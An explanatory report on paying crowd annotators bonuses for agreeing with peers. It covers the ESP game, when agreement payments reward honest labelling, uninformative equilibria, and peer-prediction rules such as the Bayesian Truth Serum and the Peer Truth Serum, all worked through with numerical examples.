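# Bonuses for Agreeing with Other Annotators: Their Effect on Subjective Labels and When Workers Game Them

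## What an agreement bonus is and why requesters use one

Companies and researchers who need many human judgements often buy them on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where a requester posts small tasks and many workers do them for modest sums. A peer-consistency bonus is extra pay that depends on whether a worker's label matches the labels other workers gave to the same item. The simplest version is the plain agreement payment, which much of the literature calls output agreement. The worker gets a fixed sum for a match and nothing otherwise. Requesters use it when they have no answer key to check labels against.

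In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group answered the second group's question with only a short definition and agreed 72.5% of the time, so it was the detailed guidelines that raised agreement, not the wording of the question.

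Some of the disagreement in the first group was probably honest, and some was probably careless. Nobody can tell from the labels alone how much of each there was, but a requester who wants to pay for careful work needs a way to distinguish them.

### Where gold questions stop working

Requesters usually check workers with gold questions, which are items whose correct labels they already know, mixed in with the rest. Workers who miss too many lose their bonus or the job. To use gold questions for hate speech, the requester must first decide whose answer counts as correct.

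One option is to treat one person's labels as the correct answers. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset of propaganda, sentiment and emotion labels, one author labelled about 400 texts as ground truth. To qualify, annotators had to match more than 70% of a test set drawn from these texts. During the work, the team told annotators when their label differed from the ground truth, and discarded work that scored below 70%. When the question is which emotion a text carries, an annotator who disagrees with that author may have made a mistake or may have read the text differently, and this procedure penalises both.

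The other option is to use only items on which nearly everyone agrees. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue for this in preference labelling, where annotators pick the better of two chatbot responses. An item that splits people 50/50 cannot separate a thoughtful annotator from one who clicks at random. They therefore use a model trained to predict human preferences, and choose as gold items those with a predicted probability furthest from one half. In a trial with 90 Prolific annotators, passing or failing these items predicted accuracy on the remaining items better than passing or failing planted instructions such as "Please select the first option". *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) takes a similar approach. Ten of every 50 samples are near-certain cases of inappropriate content, and the check requires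 native speakers to flag more than 95% of them.

Gold tasks, which have known answers, catch workers who are not reading at all, but they reveal very little about how workers handle the contested items, which are the reason for hiring several raters. A worker can skim closely enough to catch the blatant cases and guess on the rest. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, note that gold filtering leaves in workers who take shortcuts only some of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, judge that inserting enough known-answer tasks to get the incentives right would waste a great deal of effort. By contrast, other workers' labels cover every item, and a requester who collects several labels per item has already paid for them.

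### Three kinds of task that people call subjective

In this report, a subjective task is one on which careful, honest workers can give different answers. Such tasks have quite different goals, and a bonus that improves the labels for one can make them worse for another.

**Hidden-answer tasks** have a correct answer that is expensive or impossible to check. *Human Computation* (Law and von Ahn, 2011) gives two examples: doctors judging from a patient's file whether there is cancer when a biopsy is unavailable, and geologists looking for volcanoes in pictures of Venus. The experts may well disagree, but there is still a correct answer, so better labels are those that are more often correct. Applying a written content policy is close to a hidden-answer task, since whoever wrote the policy can rule on the hard cases.

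In **shared-perception tasks**, requesters want to know what most people in some population see or feel. Law and von Ahn call this "cultural" truth, and give as examples the emotion a piece of music evokes and the attractiveness of a celebrity. Labels are better the closer they are to that population's typical answer, which a requester can check by asking a large new sample of its members without offering a bonus for agreeing. The choice of population matters because mothers, for example, may be stricter than college students about what counts as a pornographic website. A worker who sets aside an odd personal reaction and reports what others would see may well improve the data.

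**Own-opinion tasks** ask for each rater's own view, as a survey does. Better labels match what each rater thinks after reading attentively, so the spread of answers has to be right as well as the majority. Workers who defer to the crowd make these labels less accurate. Higher agreement is not evidence of quality, because it can come from workers being more careful or less candid. Röttger and colleagues cite work showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Researchers could not have found this difference if all the annotators had converged on one answer.

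The hate-speech job can be any of these, depending on the requester. It is a hidden-answer task for a platform that enforces written rules, a shared-perception task for a company that wants to know what its typical user would find hateful, and an own-opinion task for a sociologist studying who is offended by what. Requesters often do not say which one they mean, and Röttger and colleagues complain that most language datasets did not specify the type of task.

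### Forms of the bonus

Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, set out two basic versions. In both, every worker receives a base payment *b* for answering and a bonus *B* for meeting the agreement criterion. Under peer matching, the requester picks one other worker at random from those who labelled the item and pays *B* if the two labels are the same. Under majority matching, the comparison is with the majority of all the other workers on the item, and a tie counts as a match for either label. If looking at the item properly costs the worker *c* in time and attention, the worker can expect to come out with

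*b* + *B* × (probability of a match) − *c*.

Suppose the bonus is 10 cents and four other workers have split three to one for "not offensive". Under peer matching, "not offensive" earns 7.5 cents on average and "offensive" earns 2.5. Under majority matching, "not offensive" earns 10 cents and "offensive" earns nothing. Majority matching removes chance from the payment, but it also removes any reward for a minority label.

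A requester can also deduct money for disagreement. Paying 15 cents and deducting 10 for a mismatch is the same contract as paying 5 cents and adding 10 for a match, but workers may not feel that the two are the same. Rejecting the work, the bluntest penalty on Mechanical Turk, affects more than pay, because workers with too many rejections can lose access to the platform. Faltings and colleagues prefer bonuses for that reason.

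Requiring an exact match is harsh on a rating scale, since a 6 and a 7 out of 10 are nearly the same opinion. Requesters can instead pay for any answer within a set tolerance, or pay more the closer two answers are. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses the second scheme. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes a similar experiment, in which Mechanical Turk workers acting as reviewers were paid 20 cents to give nine scores each. Some could earn up to 10 cents more, in proportion to the number of reviews similar to their own.

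When there is no answer key, requesters can also pay workers for agreeing with themselves rather than with their peers. In most of the experiments in *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), participants answered some trials twice and earned up to a dollar for consistency. This doesn't penalize honest dissent, but a lazy worker can also be consistent by following a fixed rule of their own.

### Effort and honesty

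Requesters hope that a bonus will solve two problems, low effort and misreporting. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that flat pay per item favours speed over accuracy. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's example, a worker hired to screen images for objectionable content can declare them all clean without looking. Misreporting happens when a worker looks, forms a view, which economists call the worker's signal, and then submits something else.

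Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates misreporting with a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that others will, is better off writing "lynx". Flat pay would give this player no reason to withhold the more specific answer but, as Lehmann also notes, no reason to put effort into it either. An agreement bonus therefore gives workers a reason to look carefully, but also a reason to misreport what they see when they expect others to answer differently.

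Faltings and colleagues argue that a bonus can encourage both honesty and effort if it pays enough more for honest answers than for dishonest ones. Any answer a worker could submit without looking at the task could also be submitted after looking, so the only gain from skipping the work is the effort saved. If the honest answer earns more than every dishonest one by more than that effort is worth to the worker, the worker does better by doing the task.

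Whether honesty does pay depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often a label is given across the whole batch. The hate-speech experiment has the numbers to show it. Röttger and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the personal-opinion group, a plain agreement payment would have rewarded not reading the posts more than reading them. Kappa was 0.20 and raw agreement was 73.9%, which puts chance agreement at about 67%. With two labels, that means one of them made up roughly 80% of the total. A worker who gave that label to all 200 posts unread would match a randomly chosen member of the group about 80% of the time, while actual members matched each other 74% of the time. In the group with detailed guidelines, kappa was 0.78, and the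 same calculation gives about 83% for the non-reader and 94% for the readers, so the payment would have favoured workers who read the posts.

A worker's pay also depends on how the other workers answer, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no worker can gain by being the only one to change. Honest labelling by everyone can be an equilibrium. Everyone always answering "not hateful" can be one too, because a worwho alone labelled honestly would lose the bonus on each hateful post. This second case is called an uninformative equilibrium because the labels no longer depend on the posts.

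Labels can drift away from what workers think through herding or collusion. In herding, workers separately shift their labels towards what they expect others to say, which requires no contact between them. In collusion, workers coordinate their labels, either by communicating or by learning a convention from repeated payments.

### Origin in the ESP game

The idea of an agreement bonus comes from the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. They built the game to collect descriptive words for images on the web, which software of the time could not supply. It paired strangers at random and showed both the same image. The two could not communicate. Each typed guesses until both had typed the same string, which earned them points and became a label for the image. A pair that agreed on 15 images within two and a half minutes earned a large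 extra bonus. The instructions asked players to think like their partner and never asked them to describe the image.

Left alone, players would tend to settle on very general words such as "man" or "picture". So once a pair had agreed on a word, the game listed it as taboo for that image, and later pairs had to find another. Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw collusion too. A large group could agree on a website to type "a" for every image, and to counter this they planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree and to substitute recorded partners from earlier games. (Players did later find ways to game it.)

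In four months of 2003, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen outsiders then looked at 20 of the images with six labels each. On average, they said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image, and that fewer than 2% of the labels were unrelated to it. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version, Image Labeler, until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

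Law and von Ahn attribute the game's success to the two players having only the image in common, which made words related to it by far the easiest to agree on. They list later uses of the same mechanism for image preference, music classification and sentiment analysis. Researchers also used it in paid work. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) combined money with asking workers to think about their peers' answers.

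Paying raters a bonus for agreement differs from the ESP Game in two ways. First, ESP players could type almost any word, so players guessing blindly were very unlikely to match unless they had arranged it beforehand. A rater who chooses between "offensive" and "not offensive" can match half the time by flipping a coin. Second, the game was almost purely a shared-perception task. A word that two strangers both think of is likely to be one that a third will search for, so agreement was close to being the goal itself. In a hidden-answer task, agreement is only a proxy for being correct, and in an own-opinion task it is hardly even a proxy.

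### The kinds of evidence

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment schemes for answers that nobody can verify and found limited, generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Mathematical models, including those of payment rules corrected for chance agreement, predict what workers who care only about money would do, given assumptions about what workers believe about each other. Experiments are needed to test whether people behave that way. When a task has a known answer, experimenters can count correct labels, but the results are most informative about hidden-answer tasks and least informative about opinions. When there is no answer key, experimenters have to compare the labels of people with and without the bonus, and a shift towards the majority can be interpreted in more than one way.

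Repeated games and simulations can show whether people discover an uninformative equilibrium when they have the chance, though usually in settings much simpler than a real labelling job. Deployed systems expose workers to real stakes for years but seldom include a comparison group. A newer worry is that workers who consult the same language model can match each other without anyone reading the item. Existing label sets, most of them collected without an agreement bonus, make it possible to estimate how much honest disagreement such a bonus could remove.

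## Theory: when paying for plain agreement rewards honest work

Suppose 10% of the comments in a batch are offensive. A careful rater perceives offence in 80% of the offensive comments and in 10% of the others, and raters form these impressions independently. Under peer matching with a bonus *B* of 10 cents, a label's expected bonus is *B* times the probability that the peer gives the same label.

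Raters perceive offence in 17% of all comments. In 8% the comment really is offensive, and in 9% it is harmless and the rater has taken it the wrong way. So when a rater perceives offence, the chance that the comment is offensive is 8/17, or 47%. The chance that a peer also perceives offence is

0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.43.

If the peer is honest, a rater who perceives offence can expect to earn 4.3 cents for writing "offensive" and 5.7 cents for writing "not offensive". If they care only about the money, they will write "not offensive". Raters who perceive no offence earn more by answering honestly, because an honest peer agrees with them 88% of the time.

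Over the whole batch, honest raters agree with each other 80.6% of the time. A rater who labels every comment "not offensive" without reading it matches honest peers 83% of the time, and if everyone does this, they match 100% of the time. Honest raters therefore earn an average of 8.06 cents per comment, a lone shirker earns 8.3 cents, and everyone earns 10 cents if all of them shirk, before counting the effort of reading.

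Majority matching barely helps. With three honest peers, a rater who perceives offence has a 44% chance of agreeing with the majority. As the number of peers grows, this chance approaches 47%, the probability that the comment is offensive, but never reaches one half.

Requesters hire several raters because weak evidence adds up. A single rater who perceives offence is more likely wrong than right, but when two honest raters both flag a comment, the chance that it is offensive is 88%. If each of them withholds the flag to earn the bonus, the requester loses that combined evidence. In an own-opinion task the loss is more direct, because the 17% of offended reactions are what the requester wanted to measure.

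### The self-dominant condition

Faltings and colleagues call a worker's beliefs self-dominant if, after seeing the item, the worker thinks their own answer is the most likely answer of a peer. In symbols, for a worker who has seen *x*,

Pr(peer sees *x* | I see *x*) > Pr(peer sees *y* | I see *x*) for every other answer *y*.

With two labels, this requires a probability above one half, which the rater who perceives offence doesn't have. With more labels, the required probability can be lower. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) gives an example with three possible answers, *x*, *y* and *z*, where workers initially expect 30%, 40% and 30% of their peers to give each one. A worker who then observes *z* revises these figures to 20%, 30% and 50%. Reporting *z* now pays best, although the worker initially expected *y* to be the most common answer.

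The same paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium under a plain agreement payment if everyone's beliefs are self-dominant and everyone knows it. If peers are honest, a worker who sees *x* and reports *y* expects to earn *B* × Pr(*y* | *x*), and by assumption this is largest when *y* is *x*. Workers can start with different beliefs and revise them in different ways. The requester doesn't need to know any of these beliefs, which is a large practical advantage over payment rules that require the requester to supply probabilities.

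The condition is easy to meet when workers observe the same thing with little error, such as when two people count the customers in a restaurant at the same moment. It is harder to meet when experiences vary. A customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation may conclude that they got a bad sample and still expect most other customers to like it. The condition is also harder to meet when a label is rare. If very few images in a batch contain cats, a worker who thinks they see a cat but isn't sure may not expect a peer to answer "cat".

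For raters as accurate as those in the comment example, the condition holds when between one seventh and six sevenths of the comments are offensive. The 10% batch falls just outside that range, but a batch just inside it is not much better, because raters must also find reading the comments worth the effort.

### Paying for the effort of reading

The raters are the same in every row of the table, and only the share of offensive comments changes. The last column shows how much more bonus per comment an honest reader earns than someone who labels every comment "not offensive" without reading it, when all the peers are honest.

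| Offensive comments | Chance that a peer perceives offence when the rater does | Honest raters match each other | Unread "not offensive" matches honest peers | Extra earned by reading (10-cent bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 80.6% | 83% | −0.24 cents |
| 20% | 57% | 79.2% | 76% | 0.32 cents |
| 30% | 64% | 77.8% | 69% | 0.88 cents |
| 50% | 72% | 75.0% | 55% | 2.00 cents |

Agreement among honest raters falls from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the incentive to read gets stronger. A requester therefore can't tell from a high agreement rate that the bonus is working.

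If a rater values the time and attention needed to read a comment at 1 cent, the bonus has to be above 5 cents in the 50% batch and above 31 cents in the 20% batch to make reading worthwhile. No bonus is large enough in the 10% batch, because honest readers earn less than shirkers there and a larger bonus widens the gap.

Faltings and colleagues (2014) give a rule for setting the bonus *B*. The requester chooses *B* so that *B* × ε at least covers the cost of effort, where ε is how much more likely a peer is to give the worker's own answer than the next likeliest one. This gives a worker who has already read the comment a good reason to label it honestly, but it is not quite enough to make a worker read it in the first place. In the 50% batch, a rater who perceives offence has a margin of 72 − 28 = 44 percentage points, so by this rule a 10-cent bonus should pay for up to 4.4 cents of effort.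 A rater who always writes "not offensive" gives up that margin only on the 45% of comments where reading would have changed the label. Shirking therefore costs this rater about 2 cents per comment on average, and a rater whose effort is worth 3 cents will shirk even though the rule is satisfied.

Deductions for disagreement can help keep shirkers out. *Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues) studies workers who differ in ability, find effort burdensome, and may lose money when they disagree with a peer. It presents payments that lead workers above a chosen level of ability to take part and make an effort, assuming the requester has some means of telling who is above that level. In the 50% batch of the comment example, if the requester adds 10 cents for a match and deducts 12.2 cents for a mismatch, an unread "not offensive" earns nothing on average and an honest label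 earns 4.4 cents. In the 10% batch, the same deduction makes things worse because honest raters mismatch more often than those who don't read the comments.

### When offence is a matter of degree

So far, each rater has seen a comment as either offensive or not. Real raters find some comments mildly rude and others vile, and have to decide where "offensive" begins. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe analyse this case in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) and get much more pessimistic results for plain agreement.

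In their main example, each worker's impression of an item is a number, the sum of a component that all workers share and the worker's own noise. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. The requester announces a cut-off of 0.1, slightly above average, and asks workers to report "high" above it and "low" below it. If workers perceived only "high" or "low", the self-dominant condition would hold comfortably, because someone above the cut-off expects a peer to be above it with probability 0.64, and someone below it expects a peer to be below it with probability 0.69.

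Suppose a worker's impression is 0.11, just over the 0.1 cut-off. Part of any above-average impression is probably the worker's own noise, so a peer's impression is likely to be closer to the average. This worker gives a peer only a 48% chance of being above 0.1, and so does better by reporting "low". Once the workers nearest the cut-off do this, it has in effect moved up to, say, 0.13, and the workers just above 0.13 have the same reason to report "low". Over many batches the cut-off keeps rising until everyone reports "low" for everything. A cut-off below the average falls instead, until everyone reports "high".

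In general, a cut-off can be an equilibrium only if a worker exactly at the cut-off thinks a peer is equally likely to fall on either side of it. In the bell-curve example, only the average meets this condition, and even there a small error is enough to start the drift. A requester who wants "offensive" to mean the worst tenth of comments cannot keep workers to that cut-off with a plain agreement payment.

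This result depends on workers seeing how others answer and adjusting over successive batches, so it applies less to people who do one job and leave. It also depends on how workers' impressions are distributed. If impressions fall into separate clusters, as they could in a batch of plainly vile and plainly harmless comments, some cut-offs between the clusters can be stable. But the pressure to misreport is greatest on borderline comments, where a requester most needs several honest opinions.

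### Why everyone giving the same label remains an equilibrium

Even where honest reporting is an equilibrium, there are other equilibria. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of a plumber whose clients report good or bad service. Before hiring the plumber, clients expect good service with probability 0.75. After getting good service, a client thinks another client would also get good service with probability 0.87. After bad service, that probability is 0.39. A review site compares a client's report with another client's and pays the first client $1.54 if both report good service, $2.62 if both report bad service, and nothing if the reports differ.

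Paying more for the rarer report makes honesty pay better than lying after both good and bad service. After good service, an honest report earns $1.34 on average and a false one $0.34. After bad service, an honest report earns $1.60 and a false one $0.60. Overall, honest clients average about $1.40. But if all clients always report good service, each gets $1.54, and if they always report bad service, each gets $2.62.

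No other choice of amounts avoids the problem as long as the site compares each report with only one other. If "good" earned at least as much as "bad" whichever way the other client reported, nobody would have a reason to report "bad", even after bad service. The same holds with the labels swapped. So for honesty to pay after both kinds of service, "good" must earn more when the other report is "good", and "bad" must earn more when the other report is "bad". A client who expects everyone else to report "good" then earns more by also reporting "good", and likewise for "bad". Any payment that makes honesty an equilibrium therefore also makes always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" equilibria.

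At least one of the two constant answers also has to pay more than honesty. Honest raters sometimes disagree, and a rater who disagrees always earns less than they would have by matching the other report. The average honest payment is therefore lower than some weighted average of the two payments for a match, so at least one of those payments must be higher than the honest average. Under a plain agreement payment the two are equal, so both constant answers pay more than honesty. In the 50% batch of comments, honest raters earn 7.5 cents each, while raters who all write "not offensive", or all write "offensive", earn 10 cents without having to read the comments.

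*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out all the equilibria of the original peer-prediction method with two signals, and notes that the honest one typically doesn't pay the most. Gao, Mao and colleagues showed in *Trick or Treat* that real players can find the equilibria that pay more.

Jurca and Faltings get rid of the constant answers by comparing each report with at least three others and paying when it matches all but one of them. In the plumber example with four clients, a "bad" report earns $12.37 if exactly two of the other three clients wrote "bad", and a "good" report earns $6.29 if exactly two of them wrote "good". Unanimous reports earn nothing and a lone dissenter gets a tiny sum, so if everyone else always writes "good", a client earns more by writing "bad".

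This solution requires the site to know how likely good and bad plumbers are and how often each does good work, since it needs those figures to calculate the amounts. It also leaves some uninformative equilibria in place. For example, if three clients always write "good" and the fourth always writes "bad", none of them gains by changing, and their reports carry no information about the plumber. Strangers would have trouble settling on this arrangement, because the three earn $6.29 each and the fourth earns almost nothing. Waggoner and Chen prove that some uninformative equilibrium exists under practically any payment rule for answers that nobody can verify.

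### Agreement payments and common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen also conclude that agreement payments can reliably get people to reveal only common knowledge, in the technical sense of facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end.

In Lehmann's lynx picture, "lynx" is common knowledge, because each player takes for granted that the other can see it too. "Iberian lynx" would not be common knowledge if either player doubted that the other recognised the species, even if both did. If both write "lynx", neither can gain by being more specific.

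Waggoner and Chen prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for any question, however knowledge is spread among the players. They also prove that without an answer key, no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers unless it relies on assumptions about what the players know. For example, if an expert is paired with a novice who can't tell a picture of an Iberian lynx from one of a Eurasian lynx, the novice will answer the same way for both pictures. The expert's payment depends only on the two players' answers, so whatever answer earns the expert the most for one picture also earns the most for the other, and the expert has no financial reason to tell them apart.

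The self-dominant condition is one such assumption about what players know, which is why honesty can still be an equilibrium in the 50% batch. Without it, raters can rely only on what they all know in common. In the comment example, any rater may have misperceived any comment, so nothing about a particular comment is common knowledge. The raters do all know the base rate, and in the 10% batch the best answer from the base rate alone is always "not offensive". In real batches, some comments contain slurs that everybody recognises and expects others to recognise, so raters can still label those comments "offensive". A coded insult that only some raters know presents the same problem as the Iberian lynx.

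Second-guessing can make players abandon even answers that both know to be right. Waggoner and Chen show this with a numerical example, adapted here to use comments instead of abstract symbols. Suppose 40% of comments are harmless, 35% are coded insults and 25% are open insults. Ann recognises every insult but can't tell which ones Ben will recognise. Ben recognises only the open ones.

1. When Ben notices no insult, the comment is harmless with probability 0.53, so he writes "not offensive".
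2. When Ann sees an insult, there is a 58% chance that it is one of the coded ones, on which Ben writes "not offensive". She therefore writes "not offensive" too, and now does so on every comment.
3. Ben works this out, and writes "not offensive" even on open insults.

Both annotators now give every comment the same label, although 60% of the comments are insults and both recognise the obvious ones. The problem is less severe with numerical ratings. If the payment falls with the squared distance between two ratings, the same kind of reasoning leads both annotators to give the average rating that their common knowledge supports. That average is a sensible estimate for some shared-perception tasks, but it is not what either annotator personally thinks.

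The collapse requires Ann and Ben to know a lot about each other's abilities and to reason several steps ahead. Most people paid a few cents per label probably do neither. The 10% batch is more worrying because a rater there needs only one step of reasoning, which is that since offensive comments are rare, the other person probably said no.

### When the plain payment is likely to work

Faltings and colleagues (2014) defend paying for plain agreement in a wide range of crowdsourcing tasks. When the answers are not very skewed towards one label and workers are fairly confident in what they see, the self-dominant condition is likely to hold, and the requester needs nothing more complicated. Requesters can also reduce the skew if they can first sort the comments with software so that about half of those sent to raters are offensive, which moves them from the top row of the table to the bottom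 one. For batches that stay skewed, payment rules that correct for the base rate can make honesty pay where plain agreement doesn't.

The condition is also about what workers believe, which may not match the true frequencies. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, a bias called the false-consensus effect or social projection. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2017), in *Inducing honest reporting of private information in the presence of social projection*, study agreement payments for people with this bias. A small amount of it would be enough to make raters report honestly in the 10% batch. A rater who perceives offence there has a 43% chance of matching a peer by saying so, and will say so if they believe the chance is above 50%.

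Honesty that rests on a mistaken belief about one's peers is more likely in short jobs than in long ones, because the belief may not last. Faltings and colleagues point out that workers who keep seeing the same answer develop a bias towards it. Someone who has just classified ten positive reviews, for example, can easily overlook that the eleventh is negative. Similarly, a rater who starts the 10% batch expecting others to share their reactions may expect "not offensive" from everyone after a few hundred mostly harmless comments.

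The defence also relies on crowd workers usually being strangers who can't talk to each other, and so would find it hard to agree on a constant answer. This is a good argument against collusion in the 50% batch, where a rater who switches alone from honest reading to a constant "not offensive" loses 2 cents per comment, minus the value of the effort saved. It fails in the 10% batch, where each rater gains by switching alone, so raters herd onto the constant answer without needing to coordinate.

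Even in balanced batches, the protection depends on how many other raters are shirking. Suppose some raters in the 50% batch label every comment "not offensive" to avoid the effort of reading, and the rest are honest. Once more than 31% do this, a rater who finds a comment offensive is more likely to match another rater by labelling it "not offensive", so honest raters have a reason to switch too. If raters value the effort of reading a comment at 1 cent and the bonus is 10 cents, the threshold falls to about 15%. In the 20% batch, the threshold is 12% even if reading takes no effort.

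## Theory: payment rules designed to make honesty pay

In the batch where 10% of comments are offensive, a rater who finds a comment offensive expects only 43% of peers to agree, so a plain agreement payment rewards them for saying it isn't. But before reading the comment, they would have expected only 17% of peers to label it "offensive". Peer prediction is the family of payment rules that score a report against other people's reports so that honesty is an equilibrium. These rules reward the rise from 17% to 43%, whereas plain agreement rewards only the final figure.

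### Scoring a label as a forecast

The name comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). In this method, raters submit only a label. The requester converts each label into the forecast that an honest rater with that impression would make about a peer's label, and pays according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be. The payment uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probabilities they believe.

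In the 10% batch, "offensive" counts as a forecast of 0.43 that a peer will write "offensive", and "not offensive" counts as a forecast of 0.12. One proper scoring rule pays

10 cents × (1 − (forecast − outcome)²),

where the outcome is 1 if the peer writes "offensive" and 0 if not. Writing "offensive" then earns 6.7 cents if the peer agrees and 8.2 cents if the peer doesn't. Writing "not offensive" earns 9.9 cents if the peer agrees and only 2.2 cents if the peer doesn't. A rater who perceives offence can expect 7.5 cents for saying so and 6.6 cents for denying it. A rater who perceives none can expect 9.0 cents for an honest label and 8.0 cents for a false one.

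The requester has to know the base rate and the raters' accuracy to calculate these amounts. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that accuracy isn't fixed in paid labelling, because it depends on how hard each worker chooses to work.

For honesty to pay, raters also have to hold the beliefs that the requester attributes to them. Under this scoring rule, a rater earns more by picking the label whose forecast is closer to what they expect, and the halfway point between the two forecasts, 0.12 and 0.43, is about 0.27. A rater who recognises a coded insult, but thinks that only one peer in five will, earns more by writing "not offensive". This is a serious weakness for own-opinion tasks, where the requester most wants to hear from people who know they are in a minority.

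The payments also still reward raters for all giving the same constant answer. If everyone marks every comment "not offensive", each rater gets 9.9 cents, while honest raters average 8.7 cents. Jurca and Faltings's plumber payments had the same problem.

### Asking raters to predict each other

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the need for the requester to know anything in advance. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, raters give their own answer and also predict what share of raters will give each answer. The answer earns

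ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions. An answer therefore scores well when it is more common than people predicted, however rare it is. A second part of the score rewards good predictions. It is a constant times the sum, over all answers, of

actual share × ln(own prediction / actual share),

which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

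Suppose a large number of honest raters label a comment from the 10% batch. Those who perceive offence predict that 43% will write "offensive", and the others predict 12%. If the comment really is offensive, 80% write "offensive" against a mean prediction of 33.1%, so that answer scores ln(0.80/0.331) = 0.88. If it is harmless, 10% write "offensive" against a mean prediction of 13.3%, and the answer scores −0.29. A rater who perceives offence thinks the comment is 47% likely to be offensive and 53% likely to be harmless, so their expected score is 0.26 for writing "offensive" and −0.50 for writing "not offensive". The honest answer has the higher expected score even though the rater expects most others to disagree.

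This works because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's opinions. Someone who finds a comment offensive will expect that reaction to be more common than the average rater predicts. Raters who don't reason this way, or who start from very different ideas about the population, may not earn the most by answering honestly.

The rule also needs many raters per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantees hold only as the number of raters grows without limit, and paying for that many labels is unaffordable. Other researchers have built a "robust" version for small groups. It takes one peer's prediction, shifts it up or down according to the rater's own label, and scores the result against a third rater's label. But raters who always give the same label, and predict that everyone else will, earn the maximum reward under this version.

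Asking for predictions also doubles the work. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, prefer rules that collect only labels, because people reason badly about probabilities and interfaces for stating them are awkward to build. Lehmann thinks most rules in this literature are too complex to explain to participants, which also makes them hard to test.

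### Paying more for rarer labels

The Peer Truth Serum keeps the form of a plain agreement payment and changes only the amount. A worker who reports *x* and matches a randomly chosen peer earns

1 / *R*(*x*),

where *R*(*x*) is the base rate of *x*, and earns nothing for a mismatch. In the 10% batch, a match on "offensive" pays 1/0.17 = 5.88 points and a match on "not offensive" pays 1/0.83 = 1.20. A rater who perceives offence can expect 0.43 × 5.88 = 2.53 points for saying so and 0.57 × 1.20 = 0.69 for denying it. Honest raters average 1.31 points per comment, and a lone rater who gives one label to everything without reading averages 1.00, whichever label it is.

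For honesty to be an equilibrium, raters' beliefs have to be self-predicting. In symbols, for a worker who has seen *x*,

Pr(peer sees *x* | I see *x*) / Pr(peer sees *x*) > Pr(peer sees *y* | I see *x*) / Pr(peer sees *y*) for every other answer *y*.

The self-predicting condition requires that seeing *x* raise the chance of a peer answering *x* by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other answer. *x* can still be unlikely, as long as it has become more likely than before, whereas the self-dominant condition for plain agreement requires *x* to be a peer's most likely answer. With two labels, the self-predicting condition requires only that raters' impressions be positively correlated. Raters as accurate as those in the example meet it regardless of what share of the comments is offensive. A customer who dislikes a highly rated product can also meet it, even while expecting most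 other customers to like the product.

The condition can fail when there are more than two labels and two of them are easily confused. Suppose that seeing a "rude" comment doubles the chance that a peer writes "rude", from 30% to 60%, and raises the chance of "threatening" from 2% to 5%. Because the chance of "threatening" has grown 2.5-fold, more than the chance of "rude", a rater who thinks the comment is only rude earns more by calling it threatening.

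A bigger weakness is that the requester must know the base rates, and fixed base rates give raters a new way to collude. If every rater writes "offensive" on every comment, each earns 5.88 points, more than four times the honest average. Once about 6% of raters do this, even a rater who finds a comment harmless does better by writing "offensive".

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, solve this by taking the base rate from the batch itself. In their version, a worker who reports *x* earns

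α × (1 / *R*(*x*) − 1) for a match and −α for a mismatch,

where *R*(*x*) is now the frequency of *x* among all the other reports in the batch and α sets the scale. If everybody writes "offensive", *R* becomes 1 and they all earn nothing. Answering without reading earns nothing on average either, because a label given blindly matches peers exactly as often as its frequency in the batch implies.

With α = 1, honest raters in the 10% batch average 0.31 points. If reading a comment costs a rater 1 cent of effort, α has to be about 3.2 cents to cover it. The requester can add a flat 3.2 cents per comment so that nobody loses money. Raters then get 18.8 cents for a match on "offensive", 3.9 cents for a match on "not offensive" and nothing for a mismatch.

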